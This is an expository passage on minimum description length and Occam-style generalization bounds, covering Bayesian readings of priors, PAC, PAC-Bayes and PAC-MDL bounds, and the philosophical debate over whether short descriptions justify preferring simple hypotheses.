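If a hypothesis has N codewords of the same length, summing their probabilities shortens its effective code length by log₂ N bits. Neural networks have many duplicate codewords of this kind. Reordering the 100 units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, and there are 100! possible orders. Under a fixed-length code for the parameters, counting all of them saves about 525 bits. That is a lot for an email rule but negligible for a network with a million 32-bit parameters.

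On a universal computer, the two methods agree to within a constant number of bits when the hypotheses are finite strings. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* argues that this fails when the hypotheses are probability distributions over sequences. One obstacle is that running a program can show that it prints a given string, but no general procedure can tell whether two programs agree on every possible input.

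The same introduction favours the summed weight as a starting point because it is the probability that running random code produces a given hypothesis. A hypothesis can then be probable because it has one short description or because many longer descriptions lead to it. A physical theory that works in any coordinate system might be an example of the second case. However, changing the universal computer can alter the summed weights by more than a constant factor, and there is probably no way to approximate them from below. The introduction acknowledges that the version based on the shortest program is likely to be the better foundation for further theory.

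### Belief or coding choice

It is natural to read a prior as a statement of belief. Bayes's rule gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis, meaning its probability after someone has seen the data D:

Pr(h | D) = Pr(D | h) P(h) / Pr(D).

Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

−log₂ Pr(h | D) = −log₂ Pr(D | h) − log₂ P(h) + log₂ Pr(D).

The last term is the same for every hypothesis. The other two terms on the right are L(D | h) and L(h), so the hypothesis with the shortest two-part description also has the highest posterior probability under the description-length prior.

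In the email example, the short rule's prior probability is 2^360 times the long rule's. The short rule needs 282 more bits for its exceptions, so the labels are 2^282 times as probable under the long rule. The short rule's posterior probability is therefore 2^78 times the long rule's, which matches the difference between 409 and 331 bits.

The prior matters less as data accumulate. Suppose there were 2,000 emails, and the short rule was still wrong about 5% of them while the long one made no errors. The totals would be about 618 bits for the short rule and 410 for the long one. The prior would still favour the short rule by 360 bits, but encoding its exceptions would now take 568.

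Minimum message length, the school Wallace founded, fully accepts the Bayesian reading and uses a two-part code with the shortest expected length under the researcher's beliefs. Grünwald explains why a Bayesian might want such a code. A biologist may need a single evolutionary tree, because a full posterior is a mixture of many different trees and almost impossible to interpret. If the biologist picks the tree with the highest posterior probability, the choice can depend on the scale used to express continuous parameters. Minimum message length avoids this problem.

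However, averaging over hypotheses can give better predictions than relying on the single best one. Vitányi and Li describe a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. Given the evidence, the first possibility has a posterior probability of 2/3. The most probable hypothesis therefore predicts heads with probability 1/3, but someone who treats the posterior as their degree of belief should average the two predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which gives 4/9.

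Grünwald rejects the reading of MDL priors as beliefs. Researchers often use families of models that they know to be false, such as polynomials with exactly Gaussian noise. If a prior that sums to 1 over such a family were a belief, the researcher would have to be certain that one of its members is true. There is no contradiction if the weights are only a means to short descriptions. On this view, a good prior keeps the code length close to that of the best description in hindsight, even for the least favourable data. Grünwald says that Bayesian statistics has no comparable principle for choosing priors, but acknowledges that some versions of Bayesian philosophy avoid the problem of false models.

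The choice between these readings affects how people select a code and what they may conclude from the weights. It does not affect the Kraft inequality or a bound on error. Such a bound requires only that the weights add up to at most 1 and are fixed before anyone sees the data.

Vitányi and Li ask when Bayesian inference agrees with an idealised form of MDL, in which both parts of the description are as short as any program can make them. Ideal MDL minimises K(h) + K(D | h), where K(D | h) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data when given h. Their answer depends on whether the data are typical of the hypothesis, meaning that they have no regularity that would let a program describe them in substantially fewer than −log₂ Pr(D | h) bits. The hypothesis must be typical of the prior in the same sense. If both conditions hold, then

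K(D | h) + K(h) − α ≤ −log₂ Pr(D | h) − log₂ P(h) ≤ K(D | h) + K(h).

Here α is the length of the shortest program for the prior plus the length of the shortest program for the probabilities of data under h. When both programs are short, the two methods minimise nearly the same quantity. Every hypothesis is typical of the Solomonoff prior, so under that prior only the condition on the data remains. Under a uniform prior over n-bit hypotheses, the hypothesis written as n zeros is not typical, because its Bayesian length is n bits but a program can describe it in about log₂ n bits.

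Ideal MDL can go wrong when the data are not typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, and the two hypotheses are that it is fair and that it is biased. The data have probability 2^(−1,000) under the fair-coin hypothesis, so their Bayesian length is 1,000 bits, and Bayes's rule selects the biased coin. But a program can print 1,000 heads in a few dozen bits whichever hypothesis it receives, so ideal MDL finds the two hypotheses about equally good. It counts the short program in favour of the fair-coin hypothesis, even though the program exploits a regularity that this hypothesis does not predict.

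Practical MDL avoids this mistake by encoding the data in −log₂ Pr(D | h) bits, the length Bayes's rule implies. Such failures are also rare when the data come from h. In that case, by the Kraft inequality, the probability that some program encodes the data in at least k fewer bits than this length is at most 2^(−k).

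## From the prior to a bound on error

We can derive a bound on population error from the description-length prior in two steps. First, we calculate how likely a single bad rule is to fit the training examples well by chance. Then we add up those probabilities over every rule the machine could output, using the prior weights to keep the total small.

### One bad rule

Take a hypothesis h whose population error is above e. It gets any one new example right with probability below 1 − e. If the n training examples are independent, the probability that it gets all of them right is at most

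(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ exp(−en).

A rule that is wrong 5% of the time fits 100 examples with probability 0.6%, and 1,000 examples with probability 5 × 10⁻²³.

This would be enough if someone had picked the rule before seeing the examples, but a learning machine searches through many rules and outputs one that fits. Suppose it has a million rules to choose from, each wrong 10% of the time, and 100 training examples. Each rule has a 0.0027% chance of fitting all the examples, so on average about 27 of the million will.

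### Dividing the probability of failure

Let δ be the largest acceptable probability that the guarantee fails, for example 0.05. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treat δ as a budget to distribute among the hypotheses. Under the description-length prior, h receives the share δ · 2^(−L(h)). Each hypothesis then gets its own error threshold e(h), set so that a rule above the threshold fits all n examples with a probability no greater than its share:

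exp(−n e(h)) = δ · 2^(−L(h)), so e(h) = (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Call a hypothesis misleading if it fits every training example but has a population error above its threshold. The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The probability that any misleading hypothesis exists is therefore at most

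Σ δ · 2^(−L(h)) = δ Σ 2^(−L(h)) ≤ δ.

The last step is the Kraft inequality. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all n examples satisfies

population error ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is (69.3 + 3.0)/10,000, or about 0.007. Each extra bit of description adds (ln 2)/n to the limit, and so does halving δ. Cutting the probability of failure from one in 20 to one in 200,000 only raises the limit from 0.0072 to 0.0082.

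The guarantee covers all hypotheses at once, so it holds whatever order or method the machine uses to search. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) applies it to a machine that outputs the shortest rule that fits. If some k-bit rule generated the labels, that rule fits too, so the output has at most k bits and its population error is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, even if nobody knows k in advance. The paper also notes that considering many more rules adds little to the bound. If M hypotheses get equal shares of the prior, L(h) is log₂ M, so a class a million times larger adds only about 20 bits.

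Unequal shares are necessary when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose the inputs are lists of yes-or-no answers, and a decision tree of depth d reads the first d answers and then gives a label. The tree has 2^d leaves, each with a one-bit label, so a code can use d + 1 bits for the depth and 2^d bits for the leaves. If a tree makes no errors on 10,000 training examples, the bound on its error rate is 0.3% at depth 5, 7.2% at depth 10 and above 100% at depth 14.

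### Rules that make some errors

Most trained models get some training examples wrong, so we need to bound the probability of a misleadingly good score rather than a perfect one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a fixed rule with population error p has a training error of p − g or lower on n training examples is at most exp(−2ng²).

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a short proof for error rates. Let K be the number of training errors and q a rate below p. For any positive λ, K is at most nq exactly when exp(−λK) is at least exp(−λnq). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. The examples are independent, so the mean of exp(−λK) is (1 − p + p exp(−λ))ⁿ. Dividing by exp(−λnq) and choosing the best λ gives

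Pr(K ≤ nq) ≤ exp(−n KL(q‖p)), where KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

KL(q‖p) is the relative entropy between two coins with biases q and p. It is at least 2(p − q)², and replacing it with this lower bound gives Hoeffding's inequality.

The rest of the proof is the same as before. Each hypothesis gets its own permitted gap g(h), with exp(−2n g(h)²) = δ · 2^(−L(h)), and the Kraft inequality again keeps the total probability of failure below δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

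population error − training error ≤ √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With the same 100 bits, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the permitted gap is 0.06, eight times the limit for a rule with no training errors. The gap is larger because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest chance fluctuations, whatever the rule's error rate. These occur when a rule is wrong half the time. Its training error can then be a percentage point too low by chance, which is impossible for a rule that is wrong 0.1% of the time.

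McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, derives a version in which the permitted gap, √(2p(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n), shrinks with the population error p. Because p appears on both sides of the bound, one has to solve for it. If the 100-bit rule has a training error of 1%, this version lowers the limit on population error from 7.0% to 3.1%.

Using the relative entropy directly is tighter still. Here are the limits for three rules for the 1,000 emails, with δ = 0.05:

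| Rule | Training error | Limit from Hoeffding | Limit from relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 5% | 17.4% | 12.3% |
| 200 bits | 0% | 26.6% | 13.2% |
| 400 bits | 0% | 37.4% | 24.4% |

The 40-bit rule has the better bound in both columns, but its lead over the 200-bit rule falls from nine percentage points to one, so most of that lead was due to the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality. The selection rule that Zhu and Srebro compare with MDL has the Hoeffding form, apart from constants.

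The same formulas apply to a test set if L(h) is set to zero, because the rule is fixed before anyone looks at the test examples. With 10,000 test examples, the permitted gap is 0.012 instead of 0.06. The description length therefore accounts for using the same examples to choose a rule and to judge it. Langford's example is a rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those days are a test set, an exact calculation at 90% confidence puts the population error between 30% and 47%. If they are training data, and the forecaster gave this rule a prior weight of 0.1, the range is 26% to 51%. The advantage of the training-set version is that every example can be used for learning.

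### Vacuous bounds

A neural network with a million weights, stored at 8 bits each, has a description length of 8 million bits under a fixed-length code. If it fits 50,000 training examples perfectly, the first formula gives an upper bound of 111 on its population error. Hoeffding's version gives an upper bound of 7.4 on the gap between training and population error. An error rate can never exceed 1, so both bounds are vacuous, meaning that they rule out no possible error rate.

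A vacuous bound is still true, but it shows that this description length and this number of examples are not enough to guarantee anything. It is not evidence that the network predicts badly. Solving (1 − e)ⁿ = δ · 2^(−L(h)) without the exponential approximation gives a limit about 10⁻⁴⁸ below 100%, which is no more useful.

For a rule with no training errors, the simple formula's limit on error reaches 100% when the description has about 1.44 bits per training example. With 50,000 examples, that is 72,000 bits, or 0.07 bits per weight for this network. With the 8-bit code, it would take about 55 million examples to bring the limit down to 10%.

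A different code can help if the network has some regularity. McAllester describes a code for networks in which most weights are zero. It encodes the number of non-zero weights, then the position and value of each. If only 500 of the million weights were non-zero, the description would take about 14,000 bits. If such a network fitted all 50,000 examples, its population error would be guaranteed to be at most 19%.

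Bounds of this kind can also be useful for smaller models. Langford applied one to decision trees, describing each tree by the sequence of choices the learning algorithm made while building it. None of the bounds was vacuous, and on some of the smaller data sets they were tighter than the bounds from training on 80% of the examples and testing on the other 20%.

### From Occam's razor to PAC-Bayes

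The argument goes back to *Occam's razor* (1987), by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues. They used Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, now called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires a learner to output, with high probability, a rule with low population error. They proved that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the examples is also a fast PAC learner. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* credits them with the term "Occam algorithm" for such a method and notes that the setting assumes noiseless, independent examples.

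The chapter *Occam's Razor* in Kearns and Vazirani's textbook shows how much compression the proof needs. The description can grow with the number of examples n, but at most in proportion to n^β for some β below 1. The bound on the error then shrinks like n^(β−1). Lowering the bound tenfold takes 100 times as many examples if β is 0.5, and ten billion times as many if β is 0.9. A lookup table that stores every training example grows in proportion to n, so the proof gives it no guarantee even though it always fits the training data, and Kearns and Vazirani would not expect it to predict anything.

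McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved guarantees for an arbitrary prior over an arbitrary set of rules, including rules with continuous parameters. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a distribution Q over hypotheses, which the learner may choose after seeing the data. To make a prediction, the learner draws a hypothesis at random from Q. Researchers call Q the posterior, although it need not come from Bayes's rule. In Langford's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

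KL(training error of Q ‖ population error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ)) / n.

The left-hand side is the relative entropy between two error rates, each averaged over hypotheses drawn from Q. It is set to zero if the population error is the lower of the two. The term KL(Q‖P) on the right-hand side is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over hypotheses h drawn from Q, and measures how far Q departs from the prior P.

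If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, the average is ln(1/P(h)). Under the weights 2^(−L(h)) this equals L(h) ln 2, and dividing the weights by the Kraft sum cannot increase it. In this case the PAC-Bayes bound therefore reduces to the bound for a single rule, apart from an extra ln(n + 1) term. With 10,000 examples, that term has the same effect as 13 more bits of description. For the 100-bit rule, it raises the permitted gap from 0.060 to 0.064.

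The learner can reduce KL(Q‖P) by spreading Q over many hypotheses. If Q gives equal weight to 2^k hypotheses of L bits each, KL(Q‖P) is (L − k) ln 2. Suppose a model takes 1,000 bits to state, but 2^900 settings of its parameters do equally well. If the learner draws uniformly at random from those settings, KL(Q‖P) is 100 ln 2, which is equivalent to 100 bits instead of 1,000.

Under a smooth prior over continuous parameters, Q must be spread out, because the divergence is infinite if Q puts all its probability on one point. McAllester's tutorial uses a Gaussian prior with mean zero and unit variance in each parameter, and its posterior Q is the same Gaussian centred on the trained weights w. The divergence is then ½‖w‖², half the sum of the squared weights, however many parameters there are. The bound applies to the average error of networks with weights drawn from Q, not to the error of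 the network with weights exactly w.

### The PAC-MDL bound

In *PAC-MDL Bounds*, Blum and Langford (2003) return to the game in which a sender transmits labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. In their version, the receiver has the inputs of both a training set and a test set, and a description is any string of bits that, together with those inputs, determines a label for each input.

Draw n + t labelled examples from one source and split them at random into n training examples and t test examples. Fix a prior P over descriptions, with weights that add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every description s satisfies

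test errors of s ≤ the largest b for which B(a, b) ≥ δ P(s).

Here a is the number of training errors. B(a, b) is the probability that, if s makes a + b errors in total, a random split puts at least b of them in the test set. Writing C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y things from x,

B(a, b) = Σ C(t, j) C(n, a + b − j) / C(n + t, a + b), summed over j from b to a + b.

The proof uses the weighted union bound again. A fixed description labels all n + t examples the same way however they are split, so its errors are fixed and only their division between the training and test sets is random. If the sets are equally large, the probability that all b errors fall in the test set is about 2^(−b). For a description with no training errors, each extra bit of length therefore raises the bound on test errors by about one.

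The main gain is that the code can depend on the inputs. Suppose a program scores each email and a rule marks it as spam if the score is above some threshold. There are more possible thresholds than finite codewords. But a threshold can label 20,000 emails with different scores in only 20,001 ways, and 15 bits are enough to specify which. If one of these labellings fits all 10,000 training emails, then with δ = 0.05 it makes at most 19 errors on the 10,000 test emails.

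Counting labellings instead of rules is also the idea behind bounds based on the VC dimension, which measures how many different labellings a class of rules can produce. Blum and Langford showed that these bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds and several others reduce to counting the bits needed to communicate the labels. *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, a web page listing Langford's papers, adds sample compression bounds to this group. In those bounds, a few training examples serve as the description of a rule, because the learning algorithm can rebuild the rule from them.

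The PAC-MDL bound limits the number of errors on one particular test set, not the population error. Its prior may depend on the inputs, but not on which of them are in the training set. Yang, Shi and colleagues give a bound alongside their measurements of regret, using a prior that does depend on the training inputs. They therefore include the split between training and test sets in each description, which adds log₂ C(n + t, n) bits.

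For deterministic training, this addition makes the bound vacuous. Suppose the trained network were wrong on every test example. A random split would produce that result with probability at least 1/C(n + t, n), which is more than the share of δ that any of the descriptions receives. The formula therefore permits a test error of 100%, however small the regret.

### Conditions for the bound

None of these bounds requires the prior to be true. McAllester's tutorial assumes no relationship between the learner's prior and the process that generates the examples. A poorly chosen prior gives the useful rules long descriptions, which loosens their bounds, but the bounds still hold. The proofs do rely on three conditions.

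**The bound holds only if the code is fixed before the data are seen.** Suppose the labels of 10,000 emails are coin tosses, and a lookup table records all of them. After seeing the labels, someone designs a code that gives this table the codeword 1. The formula would then bound the table's population error at 0.04%, although it is wrong on half of all new emails. The proof fails because the codeword goes to a different table for each set of labels. If all 2^10,000 possible tables have one-bit descriptions, the Kraft sum is 2^9,999, but it must be at most 1. With a code fixed in advance, the table would need at least 10,000 bits for a typical set of labels, even without encoding the inputs, and the bound would be at least 69%.

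A designer can prepare several codes and choose one later, provided the description states which code it uses. With eight codes, identifying the choice adds three bits to the description.

**The examples are independent and come from one source.** The factor (1 − e)ⁿ is correct only if each of the n examples is a separate chance to expose a bad rule. If 10,000 emails are really 1,000 emails copied ten times each, there are only 1,000 chances. For a 100-bit rule with no training errors, the formula with n = 10,000 would limit the error to 0.7%, but the correct limit is 7.2%. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the theory and says it holds only roughly for weather, since one rainy day makes another more likely. The words in a text depend on each other much more strongly. For language models, Finzi and colleagues use an inequality suited to sequences, then divide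 the allowed failure probability among hypotheses in the same way.

New examples must also come from the same source as the training examples. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that two rules can fit the same data and have similar guarantees but disagree on inputs from a different source.

**The loss is bounded.** An error counts as 1 and a correct prediction as 0, so no single example can change the average by much. Other losses have no upper limit, such as −log₂ p, which is infinite if the probability p that a model gives the true label is zero. Suppose a rule has a loss of a million on one example in 100,000 and zero on the rest. Its expected loss is 10, but 90% of samples of 10,000 examples contain no such case, so the training loss on them is zero.

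McAllester's remedy is to cap the loss at some maximum. This multiplies the permitted gap in Hoeffding's version by that maximum, so a cap of 10 bits gives the 100-bit rule a gap of 0.6 bits instead of 0.06. The guarantee covers only the capped loss. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) extends sample compression bounds to real-valued losses. It also covers unbounded losses under further assumptions, for example that very large losses are as rare as they would be under a Gaussian distribution.

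### An upper limit, not an estimate

The bound is an upper limit on the population error, and the actual error is often much lower. Suppose two rules fit the same 10,000 examples, one with a description of 100 bits and the other with 1,000. Their error bounds are 0.7% and 7.0%. Both bounds would still hold if the longer rule were exactly right and the shorter one were wrong 0.5% of the time.

The limit also changes with the code, but the rule's error does not. If another designer had given the 1,000-bit rule a one-bit codeword before seeing the data, its limit would have been 0.04%. Each designer's guarantee holds with probability at least 95% over the random draw of training examples. Once the examples are known, the probability that a particular rule's error is below its limit can be different, because it depends on how common good rules are.

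Langford proved that no formula using only the prior weight, the number of examples, the training error and δ can be much tighter in every case. For any choice of these quantities, he constructed a learning problem in which some rule's true error reaches or exceeds its limit with probability at least δ − δ², or 4.75% when δ is 0.05. Each rule in that problem reads a different feature of the input, and the features err independently, so every rule adds another chance of a low training error by luck. If all the rules made identical predictions instead, searching through them would add no risk, and the much tighter test-set limit would apply. Trained models usually fall between these extremes, and description length alone does not determine where.

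## Whether the bound justifies preferring simple hypotheses

The error bound is tighter for hypotheses with shorter descriptions, but it does not prove Occam's razor, although Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues published their version under that name. The proof relies only on the fact that few hypotheses can have short codewords, so it would work just as well if the code gave those codewords to complicated hypotheses.

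### Making any hypothesis short

Any prefix-free code can be changed to give one chosen hypothesis, however complicated, a one-bit description, while making every other description only one bit longer. The chosen hypothesis gets the codeword 0, and every other hypothesis gets its old codeword with a 1 in front. The new code is still prefix-free, because the first bit separates the chosen hypothesis from the others, and adding the same bit to all the other codewords can't make one of them the beginning of another.

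Suppose someone did this for the long email rule before seeing any of the 1,000 labels. With δ = 0.05, the results would be:

| Code | Rule | Description length | Two-part total | Limit on population error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Short, 50 errors | 40 bits | 331 bits | 12.3% |
| Original | Long, no errors | 400 bits | 409 bits | 24.4% |
| Recoded | Short, 50 errors | 41 bits | 332 bits | 12.4% |
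| Recoded | Long, no errors | 1 bit | 10 bits | 0.4% |

Both codes give valid bounds, but they favour different rules. The long rule has a low limit in the last row because someone gave it a one-bit codeword in advance and it then got all 1,000 emails right. If that person had known nothing about email, the rule they picked would almost certainly have made many errors, and the short codeword would not have given it a low limit.

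With a code for the integers, a designer can go further and rank all the hypotheses in any order. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: The core argument*, traces this objection to a 1978 paper by Judea Pearl. Pearl connected the credibility of a hypothesis to the length of its shortest description, but added that simplicity was incidental to the analysis, because any other set of the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results.

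### Very long programs

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, constructs a set of enormously long classification programs that have a tight bound. He numbers all possible classification programs, starting with the shortest, and, given n examples, considers only those numbered m^(m^m), where m is a prime no greater than n. There are about n/ln n of these, so by the union bound, the probability that any of them fits all n examples despite an error rate of q or more is at most about n(1 − q)ⁿ/ln n.

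With 1,000 examples, the set contains 168 programs. If one of them fits every example, its population error is at most 0.8%, again with δ = 0.05. Yet the last program's serial number has about 10^2,990 digits, and the program has even more bits than that.

Choosing the set by coin tosses avoids the objection that "program number 997^(997^997)" is a short description. Suppose someone draws 168 programs of a million bits each at random before seeing the data. Almost certainly, none of them has a much shorter description in any ordinary programming language, but the limit for a program that fits the data is still 0.8%.

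Shalizi accepts the theorem but thinks it is the wrong way to defend Occam's razor, which he regards as a property of methods, not theories. The question is why choosing the simplest theory compatible with the evidence should lead to the truth better than, for instance, choosing the one stated with the fewest "e"s. A designer can build a code that rewards either property, and the bound holds for both codes. Shalizi also separates truth from prediction, since a model known to be wrong can predict better than the correct one if the correct one is too hard to fit with the available data.

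Herrmann makes a similar case in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* by proving a parallel theorem for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses in a class. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses, since descriptions can get longer without end. They also point out that a small set of hypotheses is useless unless it contains one that fits the data. A search by description length can start at zero and raise the limit until it reaches such a hypothesis, even with no advance knowledge of it.

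That is a practical advantage over Shalizi's 168 programs, which would probably all fail on real emails. But it doesn't favour simplicity, because the recoded email language also has a codeword for every hypothesis and allows the same search. Keinath-Esmail and Louis acknowledge that other quantities with a lowest value could replace description length. They agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more credible, and defend Occam algorithms only as a convenient way to organise a search.

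### Circular priors

Bayesian defences of simplicity face a different objection, which Kelly (2005) makes in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*. The easiest defence is to give simple theories high prior probabilities and then find that their posterior probabilities are high. Kelly calls this circular, because the same procedure would support any other bias. The objection applies to the description-length prior if someone offers it as evidence that short hypotheses are probably true.

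Kelly also considers a subtler defence. Suppose a simple theory can be true in only one way, while a complex theory has 1,000 versions. To be fair, we give each theory a prior probability of ½, so each version of the complex theory gets 1/2,000. The data then rule out all but one version of the complex theory, and that version predicts the data as well as the simple theory does. The simple theory is now 1,000 times as probable as the surviving version, although we gave the two theories equal prior probability.

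Kelly answers that we did favour the simple theory, because we gave it 1,000 times the probability of each version of its rival. If all 1,001 possibilities had started with equal probabilities, the two that survived would still be equally probable. A prior that gives the two theories equal probability has to favour the simple theory over each version of the complex one. Giving every possibility equal probability instead favours the complex theory as a whole, because it has more versions. The first prior corresponds to a codeword of one bit for the simple theory and about eleven bits for each version of the complex one. The second corresponds to a codeword of about ten bits for every possibility.

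*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, an online essay, defends using a hierarchical prior. This prior spreads probability evenly over high-level theories about what the world contains, then divides each theory's share among its specific versions. Ptolemaic astronomy, for example, is one theory with many possible sets of planetary orbits. A complicated theory has more versions, so each version gets a smaller share. The preference for simplicity therefore comes from treating the theories equally and doesn't depend on the length of their descriptions. The essay argues that this is better than counting symbols in an arbitrary programming language, because it depends on a theory's claims about the world.

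The weak point, as the essay acknowledges, is deciding what counts as a high-level theory. Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy could be two theories, or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. If one had 10 versions and the other 1,000, treating them as separate theories would favour each version of the first by 100 to 1. Treating them as one theory could make all 1,010 versions equally probable. The hierarchical approach therefore replaces the choice of a language with the choice of a grouping. The essay conjectures, without proof, that reasonable groupings would still agree enough to be informative.

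### No free lunch

A more general obstacle comes from the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight types. A learner is told whether each of six types is tasty and has to predict the other two. There are four ways to label those two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last.

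Averaged over all the possibilities, every learner's error rate on the types it has not seen is therefore one half, so preferring simple rules does no better than preferring complicated ones.

This doesn't contradict the error bound. Giving every labelling equal weight amounts to assuming that a coin toss decided each label, and short rules almost never fit coin tosses. The bound still holds then, but the learner almost never finds a short rule to apply it to.

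Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no good reason to weight all labellings equally, since doing so in effect assumes that learning is impossible. They accept that no learning algorithm works in every situation, so any fixed procedure for turning data into predictions must have some bias. In their view, many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model chosen by the user, meaning a set of assumptions such as a class of hypotheses. We can prove that such an algorithm does well relative to whichever model the user supplies, though not that it will do well in every world. For the description-length bound, the code is part of that model.

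### The invariance theorem

One might hope to rule out contrived codes by requiring a universal description language, as Kolmogorov complexity does. The invariance theorem limits how far two universal languages can disagree. For any two such languages U and V, there is a constant c such that every hypothesis h satisfies

K_U(h) ≤ K_V(h) + c,

where K_U(h) and K_V(h) are the lengths of the shortest self-delimiting programs for h in each language. To prove this, write an interpreter for V as a program in U. Sending the interpreter followed by the shortest V program for h gives a description of h in U. The constant is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on h. Exchanging the languages gives a second constant for the opposite direction.

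If changing languages added 300 bits to a rule's description, in line with Kolmogorov's guess of hundreds, the simple limit on error for a rule with no training errors would rise by 21 percentage points with 1,000 examples, but by only 0.02 points with a million. For any two given languages, the difference therefore stops mattering once there are enough data.

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee about how hypotheses rank. If both constants are 300 bits, the shorter of two hypotheses in one language is guaranteed to be shorter in the other only if their lengths differ by more than 600 bits. The two email rules differ by 360 bits, so their ranking could depend on the language.

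The constant also has no upper limit across all universal languages, as the recoding example illustrates. Given a universal language U, we can define a language V in which the program 0 outputs the favourite hypothesis, and a program that begins with 1 runs its remaining bits as a U program. V is also universal. An interpreter for V written in U must contain the favourite, so the constant is about as large as the favourite's description length in U, which can be millions of bits. Kelly concludes that one could find a machine that produces as many reversals of the simplicity ranking as one liked. Excluding languages with long interpreters wouldn't solve the problem, because an interpreter's length depends on the language it is written in.

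Kelly finds a similar problem in how the data are encoded. An instrument could record green as 0 and blue as 1. It could instead record 0 for green before a certain date and blue after it, and 1 for blue before that date and green after it. If everything it observes is green, the record is all 0s under the first convention but switches from 0 to 1 under the second. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented this example to show that what counts as uniform depends on the vocabulary.

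Kelly is also unimpressed that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. Enough data will also override almost any other initial bias, so this shows only that a preference for simplicity does no permanent harm. Kelly compares the argument to saying that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it.

### Grünwald's defence of the strategy

Grünwald answers the charge of arbitrariness by pointing out that refined MDL restricts the user's choice of code. It measures the complexity of a family of hypotheses by how well the family can fit different data sets, and this measure doesn't depend on how the family is parameterised.

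His example is two formulas from psychology that relate the physical intensity of a stimulus, x, to its perceived intensity. Stevens' model is axᵇ and Fechner's is a ln(x + b), each with added noise and two adjustable parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's model, and Stevens' model fitted the sample better in 67% of trials. Refined MDL assigns Stevens' model a greater complexity, so it selects Fechner's when both fit equally well. Refined MDL removes the arbitrary code for individual parameter values, but the user still has to choose which families to compare.

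The other objection is that MDL falsely assumes the world is simple. Grünwald answers that MDL is only a strategy, a point already among the propositions printed with his 1998 thesis, *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Reasoning under Uncertainty*. His tutorial illustrates this answer with noisy points around the curve y = eˣ, for x between −1 and 1. No polynomial exactly equals eˣ, but MDL selects a low-degree polynomial when there are few points and higher degrees as more arrive, and with high probability the selected polynomials converge to the true curve.

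For a small sample, the best-fitting second-degree polynomial has about the same error on new points as on the points it was fitted to, so the user can tell from the sample how good it is. The user can't judge the fit this way if the polynomial was chosen from those of every degree.

This defence works against the charge that MDL assumes a simple world, but it doesn't explain why the small set should consist of second-degree polynomials. An equally small set of bizarre curves would also have trustworthy errors on the sample, but those errors would probably be large. Low-degree polynomials come close to eˣ because it is smooth, so the strategy's success here depends partly on the curve.

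### Simple classes

Sterkenburg defends a preference for simple classes of hypotheses rather than simple individual hypotheses. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number d for which some set of d inputs can receive all 2^d possible labellings from hypotheses in the class. Giving the hypotheses new codewords doesn't change the VC dimension.

VC dimension does not always match other ideas of simplicity. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a suitable α can produce any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points. A class containing only a few polynomials has a low VC dimension, even if the polynomials are very complicated.

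The central theorem of statistical learning theory says that training errors throughout a class are guaranteed to approach population errors, at a rate that doesn't depend on the source of the data, exactly when the VC dimension is finite. With n examples, the largest gap is at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n). In a sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization* (2026), Sterkenburg states the resulting argument as two premises:

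1. To have these guarantees, one must keep the class of hypotheses simple.
2. One should aim to have these guarantees.

The conclusion is that one should keep the class simple as a means to reliable prediction. This means-ends argument does not assume that the truth is simple. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the guarantee is relative to the class. The chosen hypothesis is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best one in the class, which may still be bad. Taking the argument to the extreme would mean using a class with a single hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn. In practice, what the user already knows about the problem limits how small a class is reasonable.

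### Trading fit for simplicity

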